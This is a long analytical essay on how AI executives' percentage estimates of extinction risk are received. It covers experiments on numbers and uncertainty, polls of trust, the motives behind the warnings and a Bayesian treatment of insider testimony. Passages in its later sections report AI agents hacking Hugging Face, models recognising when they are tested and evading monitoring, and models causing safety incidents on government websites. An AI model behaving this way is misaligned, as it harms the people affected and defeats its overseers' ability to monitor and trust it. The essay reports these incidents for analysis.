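The review adds that people often mistake confidence for expertise, but that this backfires once they can see how accurate the speaker was. A player in the pricing game who learns that the $63 item cost $20 can stop trusting that adviser. Nobody will ever be able to check a forecaster of extinction this way, so any undeserved trust that a number creates may last longer than usual.

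### What people hear in a word and in a number

Listeners also misread the words that speakers use in place of percentages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities the climate panel's terms conveyed. People placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it should have. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the error.

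If people read company documents the same way, Anthropic's "very low" sounds more dangerous than the company intends, and a figure such as 1% might calm readers. A number can therefore raise or lower the perceived risk, depending on what people would have guessed without it. Suppose an executive warns of "a real risk" of extinction. Listeners who take this to mean about 30% would think he was less worried if he said "10%" instead, but the same number would alarm listeners who take the phrase to mean 3%.

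When a speaker gives a number, listeners know what he believes and can still decide that he is wrong. This benefit doesn't depend on scientific authority. A critic who finds that percentages make people more afraid would still have to show that the fear came from misplaced trust rather than from a better understanding of what the speaker meant.

### What it costs to admit uncertainty

If numbers impress people, a speaker might fear that a caveat will make them less convincing. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports a first experiment that tested this on 1,122 people. Each read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000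 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the single figure and a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table shows differences from the group that saw only the single figure. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings vary.

| What the text added | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
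|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.45 | −0.17, possibly chance | +0.02, possibly chance |
| A sentence in words | +1.17 | −0.75 | −0.28 |

A drop of 0.75 is large. About three quarters of the people who saw no caveat trusted the number more than a typical reader who saw the caveat in words. The range barely reduced trust, even though readers noticed it.

In a second experiment, which covered only unemployment, a caveat in words again lowered readers' trust in the number, but not their trust in the writers. Van der Bles and colleagues also varied the size of the uncertainty, using ranges half or twice as wide and phrases from "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower". This hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because readers could not tell whether a range was wide. If that carries over to AI, listeners may react to "10% to 25%" much as they would to "1%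 to 60%".

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. Such averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier studies, reports that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

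These results suggest that what a speaker says about a figure can affect how much people trust it. A mild sentence about uncertainty made people trust an official statistic much less. Hinton's remark that such estimates are gut feelings is far stronger, so it should lower trust in his 10% to 20% estimate even more, and that would be justified. Journalists who print his range without the remark leave out the part that would probably change their readers' minds most.

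The comparison with p(doom) has limits, though. The unemployment figure was a measurement, whereas an estimate of extinction risk concerns the future, and the researchers treat uncertainty about the future as a different problem. The first experiment attributed its figure to an unnamed "official report", not to a company with products to sell. And since every participant saw a number, the experiments can't show whether leaving it out would have made the text less convincing.

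### How people respond to warnings of extinction

Studies of AI warnings have tested whole messages rather than the effect of the percentages in them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times. One group saw five items about existential threats from AI, another saw five about present harms such as bias, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

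The existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, but after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, it could easily have been due to chance.

It is also unclear which belief the headlines changed. Participants were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which combines a belief about what AI will do with one about what it could do. The headlines about a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone combined them too. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity in their question and later asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years. They report a consistent effect on beliefs about capability. Their experiments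 are good evidence that warnings make a catastrophe seem more possible, but weaker evidence that warnings make it seem more probable.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Shendruk and other critics fear. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. These results are fairly strong evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract ordinary readers, although legislators with limited time might respond differently.

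Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but not trust in the person giving the warning. They also did not compare a warning containing a percentage with an otherwise identical warning without one.

A longer argument may persuade people more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys from a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening among worried people.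 But the pattern suggests that newcomers are much easier to persuade, and most people who read about Hubinger's 10% were newcomers.

Believing in a danger doesn't make people pay attention to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, but only about 2% did both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who write as campaigners, argue from their own message tests that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

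A warning can attract enormous attention without a percentage, as Coxon's post did in September 2026. Hubinger's number gave editors something short to put in a headline, but the two posts differed in too many ways to tell how much the number helped.

### Afraid of AI and suspicious of its makers

Polls taken after those posts do not prove that the warnings worked. From 13 to 15 September, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore (2026) concludes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of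 AI* that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying."

That conclusion confuses perceived risk with trust. A respondent can think Amodei is sincere but mistaken, or can fear AI because of the summer's hacking incidents without having heard of Amodei.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans about trust directly. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% were therefore both worried and distrustful. Distrust may even add to the worry, because people who think these executives are reckless have another reason to fear what they are building.

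The same pollsters have asked repeatedly whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. At the end of September the share was 53%. Most of the pessimism came before Hubinger's post, and weeks of headlines about extinction didn't add to it. But the question is about daily life, and fear of extinction may have risen in the meantime.

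Other polls also found that few people trust the speakers. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports that in November 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest share for any group in the survey. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

Young adults were harsher still in August, before the September warnings. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 69% didn't trust Altman to act responsibly on AI and 70% didn't trust Musk. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than three in four respondents to the same survey didn't trust Amodei. After years of public warnings, some with percentages,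 he was no more trusted than his rivals among these respondents, though some of them may hardly have known who he was.

Executives' warnings could still borrow scientific authority, because people who distrust executives in general might find a particular warning more believable with a number in it. Polls can't detect this effect because everyone in a poll has heard the same news.

### The experiment that would settle it

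No published study appears to have shown people the same warning from an AI executive with and without a percentage. Such a study would be fairly cheap to run. Participants would first estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, among a dozen questions about other dangers so that the subject doesn't stand out. A week later, they would see a page of ten headlines, including one about the warning. That headline would contain "10%" for some participants and not for others, and the researchers would record who opened it.

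Next, everyone would read the same short article, in which a fictional speaker warns that AI may kill all humans within ten years. For half of them the speaker would run an AI company, and for the other half he would be a university scientist with no financial interest in AI. Only one other detail would change:

- The speaker describes the chance in words.
- He says that it is 10%.
- He says that it is 10%, but that this is a gut feeling.
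- He says that it is 10% according to a statistical model based on past accidents.

The last version is false, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterward that no such model exists. To choose the wording of the first version, they could ask a separate group to translate phrases such as "a real risk" into percentages, then use one with a median answer of 10%. If people took the phrase to mean 2%, the number might be more frightening only because it was higher.

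After reading, participants would estimate the risk again and rate the speaker's honesty and competence separately. They would also say whether they thought he had reached his view by counting past cases, using a model or making a personal judgement. This last question would most directly test whether his statement borrows scientific authority.

| Measure | Result that supports the critics | Result that counts against them |
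|---|---|---|
| How the speaker reached his view | Readers of the plain "10%" answer much like those who read about a model | They answer much like those who read about a gut feeling |
| Rating of his competence | Higher with the plain "10%" than with words, and lower once he admits to a gut feeling | About the same in all three versions |
| Reader's own estimate | Moves further toward 10% after the plain number than after the gut feeling | Moves about as far after either |

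If more people opened the headline with the number but the results in the table went against the critics, numbers would draw attention without adding scientific authority. Shendruk says we are asked to trust the source and not the method. If she is right, changing the speaker should affect trust more than changing the sentence. The estimates participants gave a week earlier would show whether "10%" reassures those who had started at 50%, which an average across all participants could hide.

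With two speakers and four versions there would be eight groups. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of them, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)<sup>2</sup> / 0.2<sup>2</sup> ≈ 525

people, or about 4,200 in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. Combining the two speakers would give about 1,050 people per version and a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. A result near zero would then rule out an effect on trust even a third as large as the 0.28 by which a caveat in words lowered trust in the writers of the official report.

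The researchers should then repeat the experiment with legislators' staff, who are harder to recruit but whose reactions are more likely to affect legislation. Staff who deal with risk figures from engineers and insurers every week might be quicker than the public to ask where the 10% came from. They might also be more inclined to assume that it has a basis, as those other figures do.

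## Whether self-interest weakens the warnings

After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the source of the warnings was a reason to believe them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future. An admission is convincing because it usually goes against the speaker's interests. But the same article mentions sceptics who think AI companies talk about the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. If the sceptics are right, the warnings are closer to advertisements, and a legislator should give them much less weight.

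### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for the warnings is publicity. In *Jacobe Coxone, otkud ti?*, an article for a Croatian news site, Roša (2026) suggests that a company hoping for a $2 trillion valuation may need to "promise" that its product is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Roša allows that Coxon may be sincere, but Coxon's post would still help persuade investors that something almost godlike lies behind today's chatbots.

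Altman has made a similar complaint about Amodei. In April 2026, Axios reported that Amodei had repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" right after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He competes with Amodei for customers and investors, so he had his own reason to criticize him. Five months later, he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

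Most of the evidence that the warnings are publicity is their timing. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay might be sincere but that its timing was "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. That coincidence means little if the company updates its products every week or two. Hubinger's post looks more suspicious because it came weeks before the share sale, but he was replying to Coxon's resignation, and Coxon chose the date.

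Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers speculating about what executives believe a waste of time. She argues that, whatever they think, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes. She too cites the timing of the September warnings, which came as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She adds that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in making it safe.

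David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. His original charge was "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On this account, a company frightens legislators into passing strict rules that require expensive tests and lawyers, which smaller rivals can't afford.

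Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him calling the proposed measures "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Suppose complying with a law costs any company $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

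Newport suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI are driven by something closer to religion than profit. He uses the writer Adam Becker's phrase "technological salvation ideology" for the belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. The systems that worry him are a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He argues that the companies could stop developing these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", so profit can't explain why they continue.

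Newport offers ideology as an explanation only as a guess, and he gives no revenue figures to support his premise. Current customers may not need such agents, but a company could expect large future profits from systems that work unsupervised for days, especially if they also speed up its own research. Ordinary ambition would then explain the behaviour without ideology.

Coxon attributes the warnings to sincere alarm. He denied that his own was a marketing stunt and said that executives soften their words for the press. If he is right, self-interest makes public warnings milder than private beliefs, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were made for publicity. His best evidence is the equity he gave up by leaving. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares,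 and no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" its valuation.

### Testing them against the record

The table shows how seven facts bear on these explanations. Several count against a commercial motive, but none clearly supports Newport's explanation over Coxon's, or the reverse.

| Fact | Publicity | Distraction | Favourable regulation | Belief in salvation | Sincere alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
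| Altman warned of extinction before he co-founded OpenAI | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Most heads of large technology companies dismissed the danger | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against | Says little | Says little |
| Coxon left before his shares vested | Counts against, for him | Counts against, for him | Counts against, for him | Fits | Fits |
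| The public reaction alarmed AI companies | Counts against, unless they misjudged it | Counts against, unless they misjudged it | Says little | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic warned investors of political backlash | Counts against, weakly | Counts against, weakly | Counts against, weakly | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI worked against mandatory audits | Fits | Fits | Counts against | Says little | Counts against, weakly |
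| The companies keep building | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits, if none can stop alone |

In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to advertise then, and no data centres to draw attention away from. In the statements of this kind that the journalist Garrison Lovely collected in 2024 for The Obsolete Newsletter, Altman's warnings became milder as his company grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and the only specific downside he named in his September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI a month later, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer".

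This record supports Coxon's claim that executives soften their words. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that the executives' views may have changed. One of his readers suspected that Altman had used fear to win funding and support for OpenAI, which began as a safety organisation, and stopped once safety was no longer profitable. Lovely guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015. The record doesn't show who is right, but it doesn't fit a simple rule that companies warn more when they have more to sell.

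If talk of extinction reliably raised a company's value, other technology executives would have had good reason to join in. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, Lovely found only Musk saying explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Zuckerberg hasn't changed his mind since. Semafor reports that after the employees' petition of July 2026, he was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". The comparison is imperfect, because established companies with large profits have less need to impress investors with what AI might become.

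Coxon's resignation is good evidence about his own motives, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still had money in the industry through the OpenAI shares he kept. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls his fears "heartfelt" but argues that he belonged to an organised group of like-minded people before he joined either company, and that the group helped to plan the publicity. Both claims can be true, because someone can run a skilful press campaign, at his own expense, for a cause he believes in. His resignation also doesn't rule out self-interest among the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed, since they presumably still stand to gain from Anthropic's success.

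The companies didn't behave as if the September publicity had been good for them. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* described AI labs as "in full panic" about public hostility to AI, even before Coxon's post. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. The investor Gavin Baker had already complained in August that Amodei was feeding the public's hostility. A company can misjudge its advertising, and warnings that frighten voters may still impress investors. But if the warnings worked as publicity, they should have impressed investors like Baker, and he wanted Amodei to sound more cheerful.

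The reaction also fits poorly with the distraction explanation. Opposition to data centres didn't fade when discussion turned to extinction, and Sanders had proposed both a halt to new data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Experiments on ordinary readers also found little sign of distraction. Even if the warnings do distract legislators, that would not be evidence of why people gave them.

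Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A listed risk is weak evidence on its own, but this backlash had already started. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei in October to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary", and that even officials who favour AI wished its founders would be quiet and build their products safely.

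### Rules that favour large companies

Sacks's charge should be tested separately because it concerns what the companies ask for, which anyone can look up. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a set level.

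This exemption would spare the startup its $10 million bill but wouldn't help a rival just above the limit. A company with revenue of $600 million would spend 1.7% of it on compliance, about a hundred times Anthropic's share. Sacks also objects that testing would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap America against China. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example shows that regulation needn't destroy competition, but AI has far fewer competitors to begin with because training a leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

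The companies' lobbying doesn't fully fit the charge of regulatory capture either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that his example is OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A large company seeking regulatory capture should welcome a fixed cost like audits. OpenAI's opposition is therefore evidence against Sacks's explanation, at least in its own case, but it also makes the company's public calls for oversight less convincing.

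Anthropic's record is mixed. Curi reports that in October the company proposed a federal safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed such overrides. Curi also reports that one of its senior policy staff then retreated from parts of the bill. A single national law would be cheaper for Anthropic to follow than fifty state laws. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them, so the bill could reflect self-interest, a change of tactics or poor drafting.

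Rules can also favour large companies even when nobody intends them to. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process. Legislators should worry about this advantage even if every executive is sincere, and can address it by changing the bill, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

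### Why they keep building

Continued AI development fits every explanation in the table, which weakens the oldest objection to the warnings, that people who believed them would stop. An executive who warns only to advertise has no reason to stop, and one who expects salvation from AI has a strong reason to continue.

An executive who sincerely fears AI may keep developing it because of what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer to slow down together. Continuing gains a company customers if the other slows down and keeps it from losing them if the other continues. Both therefore continue, even though they would prefer a joint slowdown.

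Sacks rejects this argument. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his reply that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He is right that they could do more without new laws, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break the antitrust law he wants to keep, and their agreement wouldn't bind anyone in China. Coxon thinks fear of competitors is real but can go too far. He described "excessive paranoia" at the labs about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pressing ahead.

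The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of concern than their statements. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Delays like these risk letting competitors get ahead, so the companies were probably worried about something. But that could have been another hacking scandal, which would be reason enough for a six-week delay even if no one was thinking about extinction.

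### Sincere speakers can be wrong

The best evidence that a speaker is sincere is that they feared AI before they had a product to sell or a job in the industry, but this can also make their warning less informative. Altman wasn't advertising a product when he made his 2015 statement, but none of today's models existed then, so he can't have learned of the danger by watching them. If Goertzel is right that Coxon feared AI before he took his first job in the industry, then what Coxon saw at OpenAI and Anthropic may have strengthened his fear but didn't cause it.

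Newport's explanation is therefore a more serious challenge than Roša's. Newport accepts that insiders believe what they say but denies that they have good grounds for it. The resignations and the backlash don't show whether insiders have good grounds, because a devout believer gives up money and puts up with ridicule just as readily as someone with excellent evidence.

A change of mind in response to an event is more informative. Altman had played down extinction for years. Then, Semafor reports, he said the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". By the end of November, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman were warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The attack seems to have made him more worried. But it is public knowledge, so legislators can study it directly and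 have little need for Altman's reaction.

### What Bayes' rule says about motives

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a legislator at first thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger from AI is serious, and then hears insiders warn about it. She needs to estimate how likely insiders would be to warn if the danger were serious, and how likely they would be to warn if it were not.

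Say that the first probability is 0.6 and that the second is 0.4, because insiders have much to gain from warnings. Her new belief should be

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. To see why, imagine 1,000 worlds that look the same to her. The danger is serious in 50 of them, and insiders warn in 30 of those. They also warn in 380 of the 950 worlds where it isn't serious. Of the 410 worlds with a warning, only 30 contain a serious danger.

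If insiders rarely warn without good reason, so that the second probability is only 0.1, false warnings occur in 95 worlds rather than 380. Her belief then rises to 30 in 125, or 24%. The same warning from the same people raises her belief by 19 percentage points in this case, compared with 2 in the earlier one.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after the warning |
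|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | About 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | About 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | About 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |

The third row describes insiders who stand to lose something by speaking. They warn half as often as those in the second row, whether or not the danger is serious. Their warning is just as convincing, because all that matters is how many times likelier a warning is when the danger is serious than when it isn't. The last row describes a true believer who would almost certainly warn in either case, so his warning should not change the listener's belief, even though he is completely sincere.

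A self-interested warning is still evidence if insiders are more likely to give it when the danger is real. Many such warnings could add up to strong evidence. Ten independent warnings of the kind in the first row would raise the legislator's belief from 5% to about 75%. But warnings from insiders who share an employer, a stock price and a circle of friends are far from independent.

Companies may also select for a certain outlook when they hire. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero. One applicant said he would be unhappy, and wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The question may help Anthropic find people who care more about safety than money, but it may just as easily find people who know what to say. In either case, warnings from ten worried employees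 are much weaker evidence than warnings from ten independent witnesses.

This calculation does not use the percentage in the warning. The legislator would learn more from Hubinger's "more than 10%" than from a plain warning only if Hubinger would have named a lower figure in a less dangerous world.

### What insiders may know

Insiders see things that the public doesn't. According to Axios, AI companies work with new models weeks before release and have early training data on future models months ahead. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. VandeHei and Allen summarise her as finding that many employees believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. They add that Amodei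 confirmed some of her reporting.

With so many sources, it's unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. But readers learn only the employees' conclusions, not the test results, so they can't judge whether a model tried to deceive its supervisors or merely scored very high on a hacking test.

Coxon could have filled some of that gap. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) credits him for forgoing his shares but criticizes him for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples, and for naming no project that a company could shut down. It quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who observed that Coxon revealed no non-public information about the practices that worried him. Confidentiality rules may have held him back. He did tell Axios that models now know when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of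 the work. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His main fear was where the race would lead, a question on which an insider has a much smaller advantage over an informed outsider.

A company's private knowledge could inform some parts of a p(doom) but not others. Internal tests might show how often a model evades monitoring, and company records might show how quickly research is speeding up or how many incidents staff caught only by luck. This evidence would help a legislator judge Carlsmith's premises about whether safe systems are hard to build and whether unsafe ones would cause great damage. But no file at Anthropic or OpenAI contains evidence of how often such damage ends in extinction.

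On 30 November 2026 Anthropic revealed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that experts judged the attack to need an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to set up an emergency review group. The announcement was also good advertising for Claude, but that hardly mattered, because publication let cryptographers examine the attack themselves, whatever Anthropic's reasons for announcing it.

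The companies have been slower to disclose other facts. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic says it briefed the government once it had finished its reviews. Even if that is true, the public had been arguing about Hubinger's 10% for a month before it learned of incidents that investigators could examine.

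Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Details of an attack on encryption could help criminals, and research results could speed up a competitor. Companies can show such material to outside evaluators instead, as Anthropic did with METR. But Sacks has questioned METR's independence, and a legislator who shares his doubts might prefer inspectors whom the government chooses and pays.

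A percentage could in principle convey evidence that its author isn't free to describe. If Hubinger had seen alarming results, his estimate might be the only public sign of them. For listeners to use it as evidence, he would have to say how much the results had changed it, for example from 4% before a certain set of tests to 10% afterward. Anthropic could then show those tests to an evaluator, who might find that they justified the increase, or that a fault in them had frightened Hubinger.
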